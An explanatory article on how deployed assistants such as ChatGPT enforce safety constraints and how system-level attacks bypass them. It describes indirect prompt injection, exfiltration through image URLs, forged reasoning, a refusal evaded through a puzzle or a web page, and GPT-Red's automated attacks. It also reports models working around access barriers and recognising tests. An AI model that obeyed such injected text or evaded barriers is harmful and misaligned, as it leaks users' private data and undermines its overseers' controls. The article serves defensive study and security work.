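# Safety constraints in GPT-4-class systems and the attacks that bypass them at the level of the whole system

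## The parts of a deployed language-model system and the rules placed on them

A language model is a program that takes a text and writes a continuation. GPT-4 is a language model that OpenAI released to paying users of its assistant ChatGPT in March 2023. ChatGPT combines the model with software that assembles the text the model receives, fetches web pages, runs code, stores notes about the user and renders the model's output on the screen. A *deployed system* is the model together with the software, tools, data and accounts that a product connects to it, and each part is a *component*.

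Companies place safety rules, called *constraints*, on what each component of these systems may produce and what may pass between components. One constraint may forbid the model to write instructions for making a weapon, and another may stop the screen from loading an image from an unknown address. Since 2023, security researchers have bypassed the constraints of ChatGPT and its competitors many times. They built *attack chains*, sequences of steps that each use a different gap and together reach a goal no single step could reach. Often none of the gaps was a major flaw on its own. The goal is usually *exfiltration*, moving private data out of the system to an attacker. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the attacks on ChatGPT that the company sees most often try to get the assistant to send secret information from a conversation to an outsider.

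### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT whether the swimming pool in her town is open on Easter Monday. This year's timetable is on the town's website but not in the model's training data, so the system has to fetch it.

Before she types anything, OpenAI's software puts a *system prompt* at the top of the conversation. This text contains the current date, a list of the available tools and instructions for calling them. Her question goes below it. OpenAI has published the exact format for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and run. Software joins all the messages into one long text, with a special marker at the start and end of each message and a header that names its role, such as system, user or tool. The model then continues this text by writing an answer or a *tool call*, a short message that names a tool and supplies its input. In OpenAI's example,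 the tool is a weather function and the input is "San Francisco".

When OpenAI announced the first tools for ChatGPT in March 2023, it pointed out that a language model on its own can only "emit text", and that another process has to carry out any instructions in that text. For a tool call, that process is ordinary software. When it reaches the marker that ends the call, it stops the model, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation as a new message, and starts the model again on the whole lengthened text. For the pool question, this loop might run twice, once for a web search and once for the town's page, before the model writes its final answer.

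The role labels matter for safety. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, explains that the application always sets a message's role, while the model generates the content. A web page therefore arrives labeled as a tool result, but the label is only more text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with conventional programs, which take different inputs through separate interfaces. An *agent*, a language model that acts through tools in a loop like the one above, holds everything in a single context, where separators mark the pieces but don't isolate them. Text from a stranger's web page can imitate text from the user, and the model may follow it.

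The last step is displaying the answer. The model writes in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures, and the display converts this into a formatted page. If the answer contains an image link, the display fetches the picture without waiting for a click. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A New Era in LLM Security* that the display must send a request to the server named in the link before any picture can appear. The request contains the full address, which can include whatever text the model put there, so loading a picture can also send that text to the server.

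### How ChatGPT gained its components

At the end of 2022, ChatGPT was little more than a model and a display. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the first tools went to a small group from a waiting list on 23 March 2023. They were a web browser, a code interpreter, and third-party plugins from companies such as Expedia, Slack and Zapier. Browsing and plugins reached all paying subscribers as a beta in May, and the code interpreter followed in July. The code interpreter runs the model's code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with limited access to data and the network, where users can also upload files for analysis. OpenAI switched browsing off on 3 July because it could reproduce the full text of a page on request, and brought it back in late September.

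OpenAI next added memory, which lets ChatGPT carry facts about a user from one conversation to another. It began testing the feature in February 2024 and opened it to most paying subscribers that April. By May 2025, ChatGPT could also draw on the user's past chats, according to Devicebase (2025), a site that reposts OpenAI's update notes. Memory makes a single conversation more useful to an attacker, because private data from earlier conversations is also within reach.

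A *connector* is a link between the assistant and an outside account such as email or cloud storage. An early version, released in May 2024, let subscribers add files directly from Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive. OpenAI now calls connectors "apps". In October 2026 it retired an older type that administrators managed and directed business customers to apps that reach the same services in real time. OpenAI abandoned its 2023 plugins, but as of 2026 it uses the word "plugin" for a package that can combine reusable instructions with connected apps.

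The newest components take actions more than they retrieve information. Since August 2026, ChatGPT's browser has been able to work on some websites where the user is signed in, though OpenAI says ChatGPT will always ask before a consequential step such as a payment. In September, OpenAI introduced dots, agents that keep working between conversations on their own cloud computers. In November, it added a wallet that lets a dot make purchases. A misled model may now have access to a mailbox and a means of payment, whereas in 2023 it could display a picture or call a plugin.

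### A model of components and transfers

A system with so many parts is hard to reason about without a common description. In February 2024, Wu and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Washington University in St. Louis proposed one and tested it on GPT-4 with plugins. They took the idea from information-flow control, an older branch of computer security that tracks where data may travel.

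In their model, a system consists of objects, here called components. An *action* is one component processing an input and returning an output without involving any other component. An *interaction* is a one-way transfer of information from one component to another, so a tool call and its result count as two interactions. A constraint applies to either an action or an interaction.

The notation records which rules a piece of information has passed. Let d₁ be the output of the first component. If a rule r₁ governs that component's action, the component sends out d₁|r₁, meaning d₁ subject to r₁. If a second rule r₂ governs the transfer, the next component receives d₁|r₁r₂.

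In the pool example, the model is the first component and the display is the second. The model's output d₁ is a sentence with the opening hours and a link to a photograph of the pool. Rule r₁ is that the model must not write private information into a web address. Rule r₂ is the *link check* (also known as url_safe or Safe Url), the test that ChatGPT applies before it loads or displays a web address. The link contains nothing about the user, so the output satisfies r₁. If the address also passes the link check, the display receives d₁|r₁r₂, which here is the model's answer unchanged, including the photograph. If the address fails, the user gets the opening hours but no photograph. If neither rule existed, the display would receive any address the model wrote.

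Information also flows the other way. Before the model could answer, it sent a search to the web tool, and the web tool sent back a page. Each transfer can have its own rule, and a rule on one doesn't apply to the others. For example, the link check at the display doesn't control what the town's web page brings into the conversation. Wu and colleagues study only flows that involve the language model, so they leave out, for instance, bugs inside a browser and transfers between two pieces of ordinary software. Their definitions don't require this limit, though, and the notation works just as well for a file sent from the sandbox to the open internet.

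### Rules the model must honour and rules that software enforces

The notation shows where a rule sits. It is silent on what enforces the rule, and for security that matters at least as much.

Some constraints exist only as tendencies of the model. They come from *safety training*, which makes a model refuse harmful requests and prioritize instructions from legitimate sources, or from sentences in the system prompt. A central example is the chain of command in OpenAI's Model Spec, which ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of an application's developer, and the developer's above the user's. Tool results, including web pages, have no authority by default. OpenAI trains models on tasks that reward this ordering and reports that the trained models are more robust to malicious instructions in tool results.

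Yet the chain of command does not keep those instructions from reaching the model. The model receives the full page and has to read the instructions without obeying them. Wu and colleagues call the enforcement of such constraints indeterminate because a model's output is highly sensitive to its input, so a rule that holds for one wording may fail for another. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its production models do not yet fully match it.

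The rule also has a sensible exception. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an October 2025 update clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, where this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. For example, someone who asks an assistant to install a program using its installation guide wants it to follow the guide's instructions. But the model must then judge which instructions the user would have wanted it to follow, and an attacker can write text that looks like part of the task.

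A *fixed rule* is a constraint that ordinary software enforces the same way whatever the model outputs. ChatGPT had some from the start. Its March 2023 browser could make only GET requests, the kind used to fetch a page, so it could not submit forms even if a web page misled the model into trying. Network controls blocked the code sandbox from accessing the internet.

Fixed rules are not always sufficient. OpenAI wrote at the time that the GET limit reduced certain risks without eliminating them. The image link shows one reason, since a GET request sends an address to a server and that address can contain data. Fixed rules also limit what a system can do. OpenAI acknowledged that a sandbox without internet access could do less, but called this the right initial trade-off.

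The two ways of enforcing a rule can look identical to the user. Suppose an assistant asks "Shall I go ahead?" before it acts on something it found on a web page. If the model asks because it was trained to, different text on the page may lead it to skip the question. If separate software blocks the action until the user presses a button, the model's output alone cannot trigger it, though the user may still press the button without reading.

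OpenAI now defends the second approach by comparing it to customer service. A company expects some callers to fool its staff with false stories, so it gives the staff rules and also uses software that caps the refunds they can grant. The cap limits the company's losses when staff are fooled, but doesn't make them harder to fool.

### Who attacks, and by what route

In a *jailbreak*, the user attacks the system by writing a prompt that gets the model to do what its safety training forbids, such as explaining how to make a weapon. In an *indirect prompt injection*, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. In the pool example, somebody with access to the town's website could add instructions for AI assistants to put facts from the user's memory in the address of an image. The assistant may well still answer the user's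 question about opening hours.

Wang and colleagues use the broader term "prompt injection", which they divide into direct injection, through the user's own input, and indirect injection, through outside resources. Of the 37 papers on attacks that they collected up to October 2025, 17 concern direct injection and 20 concern indirect injection. Most of the research on agents is in the indirect group.

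To resist a jailbreak, a model has to refuse its own user, whereas to resist an injection it has to keep serving the user while ignoring somebody else. A list of forbidden topics gives little help against injections because the separate steps are things that users request every day, such as opening a page, summarising a conversation or showing a picture. The harm depends on who wanted the steps and where the data went. Many injections are also *zero-click*, which means that they work during ordinary use of the assistant, without the victim following a suspicious link or approving anything.

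OpenAI analyses such attacks using two terms from conventional security engineering. A *source* is a place where an attacker's text can enter the system, and a *sink* is a capability that does harm when misused, such as sending data out. An attacker needs both. In the example, the source is the town's web page and the sink is the display's loading of images, so the attack fails if the passage never reaches the model or if the display does not load the address. Closing every source would leave an assistant that cannot read the web or the user's mail, so much of the defensive work concerns sinks and the paths that lead to them.

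One component can both bring in outside text and send information out. Anyone can send mail to a connected mailbox, and an assistant with permission to send mail can send it from that mailbox. A web tool brings in pages, but it also sends each address it requests to an outside server.

### Three questions for every case

Wu and colleagues turn their model into a three-step procedure, which amounts to asking of any attack which constraint the system needed, whether that constraint existed, and whether it held.

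To defend against the doctored pool page, the system needs a constraint that keeps private data out of image addresses. A tester can check for one by openly requesting an image whose address contains private data and watching whether the model refuses or the software blocks the image. If neither happens, the constraint is missing and the vendor has to add it. If the plain request is stopped, the tester tries disguised versions. If one gets through, the constraint exists but needs repair, and the vendor can train the model further, rewrite the rule, or move its enforcement from the model to software.

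For a rule that the model must follow, the third answer is usually an *attack success rate*, the share of test attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. OpenAI gives a rate of 50 per cent for one malicious email that outside researchers reported in 2025, tested with one specific user request. For a fixed rule, the tester looks for a path that the rule does not cover. An attacker who finds such a path can get past the rule on every attempt.

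## What safety training restrains and what it cannot guarantee

A company trains a language model on examples until the behaviour it wants becomes very likely, and then has to run tests to find out how likely. It cannot write a rule into the model as it would into a firewall.

### Training a model to refuse

After its first and longest round of training, a model continues text in whatever way its training data make probable. If someone asks for a nerve gas recipe and the data contain something like one, the model may write it out. Safety training comes later, usually in two stages.

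In the first stage, the company collects harmful requests, harmless ones, and ones that only sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. People or another model write a good answer to each. Training then adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make such answers more probable. In the second stage, the model writes several answers to each new request. A grader, often another model given the company's policy, scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The harmless requests are essential because a model trained only on harmful ones would do best by refusing everything.

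OpenAI's recent models also reason in writing before they answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this helps them follow the company's policies and resist attempts to get around them. (A system card is the report on safety tests that a company publishes with a new model.)

A partial refusal is often the right answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a competitor of OpenAI's models, describes a user who wanted a scene for a novel in which someone makes a deceptive phone call about polling locations. Claude worked on the scene but withheld the caller's script because it would work just as well in a real call.

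Safety training still leaves some harmful requests unrefused. Anthropic gave the same model 61 malicious coding requests ten times each, without the finished product's extra safeguards, and it refused 90.3 per cent of the time. It helped with 98.4 per cent of sensitive but permitted requests. On 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, it refused 85.71 per cent, while the older Claude Opus 5 refused 93.75 per cent.

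Such regressions are not rare. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi, quotes OpenAI as "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance" in those models, which led the company to adjust their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Zvi's companion review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes some slippage in the safeguard scores of Anthropic's newest model, though not enough to be worrying. When a company replaces a model, fixed rules in the surrounding software carry over, but trained habits may not, so the company has to measure those habits again.

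### Training a model to rank its instructions

Refusal training does little against indirect prompt injection, so the model also has to learn whose instructions to follow. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to teach this and tested it on GPT-3.5, a model older than GPT-4.

The researchers generated two kinds of training example. In the first, the lower-ranking text is compatible with the higher-ranking text. They split a request into pieces, put the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to follow them all. In the second, the lower-ranking text conflicts with the higher-ranking text, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking text. For the swimming pool question, an example would be the town's page with a planted order to recommend a rival pool. The correct answer would give the opening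 hours and ignore the order. The trained model also resisted some types of attack that were not in its training.

A fixed set of training examples becomes outdated as attackers find new wordings, so later methods generate attacks during training. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to write prompt injections that try to extract sensitive information, then trained its Gemini models to ignore them and carry out the user's original request. The company calls this "model hardening".

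The attacker in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) is a language model trained against a group of defending models. Each training scenario defines what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool, and what counts as success. GPT-Red receives a reward when a prompt injection works. The defenders receive one only if they resist the attack and complete the user's task, so refusing the task earns them nothing. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

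After the contest, OpenAI used GPT-Red to produce injections to train GPT-5.6. It had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red for every production model since GPT-5.3, and it continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal.

### Rules written into the system prompt

A company can add an instruction to the system prompt in minutes, without changing the model's weights, and tailor it to a single product. But the instruction works only as well as the model has been trained to obey system prompts.

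OpenAI measured the effect of one such rule, a confirmation policy that specifies when the model must stop and ask the user, for example before certain messages or purchases. The tests used realistic workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. GPT-5.6 Sol caused some unintended harm in 18.8 per cent of cases without the policy and 8.0 per cent with it. The share of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent.

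The policy added little for the better-trained GPT-6 Astra. With the policy, the overall rate went from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent and the data exfiltration rate from 4.3 to 4.5 per cent. One possible explanation is that a purchase is an obvious moment to ask for approval, whereas a model can leak data without recognising that it needs approval.

Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt of its claude.ai assistant improved how both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests.

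Small developers rely more heavily on the prompt. They build applications by adding instructions to someone else's model, and those instructions may be all that limits a travel planner to planning travel. In a study for the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested how well such limits hold in 199 popular applications on four platforms. They classed 178 as potentially affected by loose limits, meaning that the applications could do tasks from more than 15 different scenarios or do malicious ones. Seventeen carried out malicious tasks when the researchers asked without disguising the request.

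Applications with well-designed prompts were more robust. This is a correlation, and careful developers may have taken other precautions too, but it agrees with what OpenAI and Anthropic measured when they added and removed instructions.

### How often injections still work

The closest thing to a shared benchmark comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. OpenAI used a version with 1,810 attacks selected from contests held in early 2026. The attacks hide instructions in material that an agent reads while it writes code, calls tools or operates a computer. They are meant to make the agent do things such as steal data, destroy data or make unauthorised payments. The main score is the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts, averaged across harmful behaviours.

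The security writer Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for several companies' models in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The figures for Google's newest models come from Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026).

| Model | Attempts | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | not stated | 0% | Help Net Security |
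| Gemini 4 Argon | not stated | 0.7% | Help Net Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% | Schneier |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol show why the table is not a reliable ranking. Anthropic reports 20.0 per cent for that model and OpenAI reports 27.0, so the companies must have used different attacks or settings. Google's figures might refer to single attempts, in which case Argon's 0.7 per cent would be a worse result than Opus 5's 0.2. Each company's improvement over its own earlier models is easier to trust, and it is large. OpenAI cut its score by more than two thirds in one generation of models, and Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 its most robust model so far on this benchmark.

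A product's score may also depend on more than one model. When a safety filter stops Fable 5.1 from answering, it can pass the request to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic included this fallback in its injection tests because users will encounter it in practice.

GPT-6 Astra scored higher in OpenAI's internal tests, which use GPT-Red's attacks. It resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect injections, up from 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 99.99 per cent of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions. In another OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task could also use a message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra used the board in 27 per cent of runs but never followed the instructions.

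A model's resistance to attack also depends on the kind of work it is doing. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical screen, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded. Anthropic's later models are much better at this. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But a single figure for a model can still hide a weakness in one part of the product.

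Even if all these scores fell close to zero, there would still be good reasons not to rely on them for the safety of a whole system.

### Training changes probabilities

A model produces its answer one small piece of text at a time, drawing each piece from a range of possible continuations. Safety training makes dangerous continuations less probable for inputs like those in the training examples, but it doesn't remove them. Nobody can list all the inputs for which they are still likely.

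A test also cannot establish that the probability of failure is zero. If, for simplicity, we treat the 129 browser scenarios as a random sample with one attempt each, a model that fails 2.3 per cent of the time would pass all 129 about once in twenty such tests, because 0.977 to the power of 129 is roughly 0.05. Real attackers also look for inputs on which the model fails instead of sampling at random.

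OpenAI adds a similar caution to its own alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra, writing that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. A newer worry about tests in general is that models may recognise them. Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor. If a model behaves more carefully when it appears to be in a test, its score will overstate its safety.

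### The model cannot check who wrote a text

A role label shows which channel a text came through, but not who wrote it. The label "tool result" applies to a whole email from a colleague, including any quotes from a stranger, and to a whole web page, including comments that anyone may have written.

The malicious email that worked in half of OpenAI's tests exploited this gap. It read like a routine follow-up from a personnel department, mentioning a meeting the previous Thursday and listing ordinary chores. Further down, it said that the assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles and should submit a name and address to a compliance system. The user had asked ChatGPT to go through the day's emails and check every source that could shed light on a new employee process. The model would therefore take the information from a real personnel email and send it to a destination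 the attacker chose. Each step looked like part of the task, even though the model was breaking the rule against taking orders from a tool result.

A human employee who doubted the message could ring the personnel department, but the model has only the text in front of it. Training has made models better at distrusting unverifiable claims of authorisation, but it doesn't always work. Anthropic found that its September model accepted such claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

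Attackers can also forge the model's own reasoning. An early version of GPT-Red discovered what OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, in which the attacker's text passes for reasoning that the model has already done. These attacks worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1. After training, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was below 10 per cent. The newer model is much better at spotting this one kind of forgery, but it still judges by style.

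### The next component decides whether an output does harm

A web address that contains the user's postcode is harmless in a plain text file, but as a picture link it leaks the postcode unless the link check stops it. The model writes the same characters in both cases, and the outcome depends on software that is not visible to the model.

A blanket ban on personal details in URLs would not help much, because many legitimate services need them. A weather site, for example, may need the postcode in the URL. To judge each case properly, the model would need information about which server will receive the request, whether the URL was already public (a check OpenAI later assigned to software), and what the display will do with the URL.

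The system prompt could describe some of the surrounding software, but that description can be wrong or out of date. In one case, a ChatGPT code sandbox was described to the model as sealed when it was not. Products also change faster than models. If an engineer changes how a product displays links, a previously safe output may become a leak, and no test of the model alone would reveal it.

### Attackers adapt and try again

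Repeated attempts can make an attack with a 1 per cent success rate likely to work at least once. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Real attempts are only partly independent. In a Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with a hundred. The formula, which assumes independence, predicts about 38 and 99 per cent. The actual rates are lower because some scenarios are easy to break and others are very hard. If an attack always worked on 5 scenarios out of 100 and never on the rest, the success rate would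 be 5 per cent whether the attacker tried once or a thousand times. The formula therefore overestimates the attacker's success when attempts are of the same kind, although a hundred attempts still raised the success rate about thirteenfold.

An attacker can also send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes, as Anthropic points out. If each assistant that reads it has a 0.2 per cent chance of obeying, which is the single-attempt figure for Opus 5, the attacker would hijack two of the thousand on average. If the attempts are independent, the chance of hijacking at least one is about 86 per cent. Most users would be safe, but that would probably be enough for an attacker who doesn't care whose data he gets.

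The arithmetic so far does not account for *adaptive* attackers, which study each failure and change the next attempt. OpenAI had GPT-Red and human attackers target GPT-5.1 in a copy of a published injection contest, with scenarios different from those in GPT-Red's training. The humans succeeded in 13 per cent of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84 per cent. An attack success rate therefore always depends on the attacker as well as the model.

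GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first practised on a simulated copy, watching which tools the agent called, and then attacked the real one. It got the agent to mark an expensive item down to 50 cents and to order a new item worth over 100 dollars and offer it at the same price. It also cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and in July 2026 new safeguards were still being tested.

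Anyone can open an account with a commercial assistant, send malicious emails to their own mailbox until one works, and then send that one to somebody else. The victim and the victim's employer see only the final email, so it is hard for them to tell how many attempts came before it.

Defences that look strong against a fixed list of attacks often do badly against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences, including special prompts, extra training and filters. They tailored their attacks to each defence, using reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, although the majority had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero. Similarly, SecurityBrief UK reports that Google DeepMind's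 baseline defences for Gemini sharply reduced the success of basic attacks but did less well against adaptive ones.

Those results predate the present generation of models, and the academic attackers had more computing power and access than most criminals will have. But the lesson about fixed tests applies to new models too. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models score near the maximum on them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections, the attacks closest to its own training. By OpenAI's count, the same model failed within 15 attempts in more than a quarter of cases on Gray Swan's indirect attacks. The tests measure different weaknesses and allow different numbers of attempts, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The second test is closer to what a stranger with a web page would try.

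### Layers that share a weakness

The usual response to an imperfect defence is to add another. Suppose a system has three layers and each stops 90 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of attacks get past all three. If the same attacks get past every layer, the second and third add nothing, and 10 per cent get through. Testing each layer separately gives 90 per cent in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, a tester has to run the attacks that pass each layer against the next one.

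A popular extra layer is a classifier, a smaller program that reads incoming text and tries to flag injections before the model sees them. OpenAI argues that classifiers usually miss fully developed attacks like the personnel email. Early injections were crude commands that a filter could recognise, but newer ones borrow from social engineering, the use of a plausible story to get people to hand over secrets. To flag the personnel email, a classifier would have to detect that the meeting never happened or that the compliance system was bogus. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The model faces the same difficulty, so it is likely to miss the same attacks as the classifier.

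Layers that check different things are less likely to fail together. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan web pages and emails, checks within the model, and fixed rules outside it that limit which addresses Gemini can open or send information to. Google says it combines them because system prompts alone cannot solve prompt injection and no detector catches every attempt. A persuasive email might get past both the classifier and the model, since both respond to its wording. The address rule depends only on the destination, so an attacker would need a second, different trick to get past it, such as finding a permitted address that passes data on.

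### The case for relying on the model

OpenAI's post of March 2026 also contains the best argument for safety training. The company writes that most of the attacks on ChatGPT it knows of fail because safety training makes the assistant refuse. Few organisations see as many real attacks, so this deserves weight. But the evidence is limited because a refusal leaves a trace, while a successful theft may go unnoticed. Training still stops most attacks, so the failures above do not show that it is useless.

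Training also covers situations that no written rule addresses. A fixed rule blocks the actions its writers anticipated, and it can also disable useful functions. According to OpenAI, training against GPT-Red made its models more robust without reducing their ordinary abilities or increasing needless refusals.

Safety training even helps the fixed rules hold. In one set of tests, OpenAI put models in front of a barrier, such as an error message denying access. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work around the barrier in 64 per cent of runs, against the spirit of the restriction, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19 per cent. These were mostly low-stakes situations without the product's other controls, but a model that keeps looking for workarounds will eventually find a gap in a rule that was sound enough for ordinary use.

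OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human agent. The trend in the scores makes this believable. A very capable model might notice that a personnel department has no reason to address an AI assistant directly, or decline to send anything until the user confirms the story. But OpenAI adds that using such a model is not always feasible or cost-effective. Companies run smaller, cheaper models for many tasks, and an attacker can target the weakest one with access to the data.

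Matching or beating a human employee would not justify removing a model's limits, because businesses cap what even clever and trusted staff can pay out, as in OpenAI's refund example. Intelligence also cannot supply facts that are missing from the context, such as who really wrote a message or what the display will do with a link. At best, a clever model can detect that the information is missing and stop, but an assistant that stopped every time this happened would be tiresome to use.

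According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. As well as the model's intelligence, the company relies on a link check to detect when a successful attack on ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to an outsider. The software then either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and instructs the model to find another way to do the task.

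## GPT-4 with plugins: private chats stolen through a web page (2023–2024)

For most of 2023, ChatGPT displayed images from any web address without checking the link, although early that year researchers had already published the ideas behind a theft of private chats. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on a real product. Earlier work had assumed that attackers type their own prompts. Greshake and colleagues instead hid instructions in a part of a web page that browsers do not show, and opened the page beside Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 assistant, which could read it. The instructions told the assistant to find out the user's real name but did not script the conversation. Bing Chat asked the researcher, who was posing as a journalist, about plans for the next day, then about work, then about a pen name.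 It then recommended a link to a "secret online community", with a scrambled copy of the name in the address.

The user had to click that link, but Greshake and colleagues also pointed out that an assistant can leak data just by reading, because every search it runs and every page it fetches sends some text to a server.

In *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, the software engineer Roman Samoilenko described an attack that needed no click. He tested it on the ChatGPT version of 14 March 2023. A hostile website secretly added instructions to any text that a visitor copied. If the visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT, the assistant ended its answer with a transparent one-pixel picture whose address contained part of the conversation. The instructions could also make ChatGPT add such a picture to every later answer. The attack was unreliable because ChatGPT's output varies from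 one run to the next. Samoilenko found it easy to steal the user's last message or a piece of code, but very difficult to steal passwords. He thought OpenAI should stop ChatGPT from including such pictures in its answers.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found the same leak independently a few days later. He showed that with plugins the victim no longer had to paste anything, because a plugin could fetch the instructions along with a web page. He reported the leak on 9 April 2023, and OpenAI later told him that displaying pictures this way was a feature and that it planned no changes. Bing Chat had the same problem, and Microsoft told him in June that it had fixed it. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* attributes the fix at least partly to a fixed rule in the browser that lets pictures load only from a short list of Bing's own servers.

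### Pictures the model should not link to

In their February 2024 study, Wu and colleagues applied their three-step procedure to five places in GPT-4 with plugins, starting with the model on its own.

The display loads any picture the model links to, so the researchers reasoned that the model should not link to arbitrary outside pictures. When they openly asked for such a link, GPT-4 replied that it could not output one. OpenAI had evidently seen the risk and trained or instructed the model not to write these links.

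The researchers got around the refusal in two ways. In one, they gave GPT-4 a puzzle with a few worked examples that implied the solution was to join two pieces of text. One of the pieces was the picture link, so a correct solution had to contain the forbidden output. In the other, they put the plain request on a web page and asked GPT-4 to open the page with a plugin. GPT-4 then wrote the link.

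The web page is the more worrying case, because the researchers did nothing to hide what they wanted. GPT-4 refused the request when it came from the user but carried it out when it came from a stranger's web page, although a sensible system would trust the user more. Greshake and colleagues had seen something similar in Bing Chat, which ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak but accepted such text from a page. Both companies had apparently guarded the chat box, where jailbreaks came from, and had given less thought to text from other sources.

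### Files that outlived their chat

People would expect a file they upload to the code sandbox in one chat to stay out of the next, so the system needs a constraint that isolates sessions from each other. Wu and colleagues uploaded a file, deleted the chat, and opened a new one. When they asked for a list of files, the old file was still there, even when they used another device. OpenAI had not isolated the sessions at all, so they did not need to disguise their request.

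The harm is not obvious, because the person who found the file also owned it. Wu and colleagues imagine a user who deletes a chat, believing this also deletes its files. The user later uploads some public data, asks ChatGPT to merge everything in the sandbox into one document, and shares the result, which includes the secret file.

In late 2023, OpenAI began to let customers build and publish GPTs, customised versions of the assistant with their own instructions and files. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes how an attacker could exploit them. Each user had a private sandbox, but all the GPTs the user opened shared it. The maker of a malicious GPT could therefore read or overwrite files from the user's other chats, such as a spreadsheet of personal finances. Confidential reference files that a company put into a private GPT were also exposed, because the sandbox copied them into the shared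 space as soon as that GPT ran code.

Rehberger reported the flaw to OpenAI in November 2023. OpenAI confirmed that it was a security problem but did not answer his later questions, so he published it after more than 90 days. OpenAI fixed it in May 2024. Google's assistant, which also ran code for its users, did not seem to share files between chats, so isolating each chat's files was feasible.

### Consent written by the attacker

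An attacker can also use a web page to try to make ChatGPT call a second plugin. Rehberger demonstrated this in 2023 with the plugin from Zapier, a company that connects online services. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a web page contains instructions for ChatGPT to find the user's latest email through Zapier, summarise it, add the summary to a URL on the attacker's server, and open that URL. ChatGPT sometimes asked for permission before such steps, so the page also stated that permission was not needed.

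Zapier responded quickly by requiring an authenticated confirmation from the user. Rehberger stresses the word "authenticated". If opening a plain link in the chat had been enough to confirm, the attacker could have used the web page to instruct ChatGPT to open that link too.

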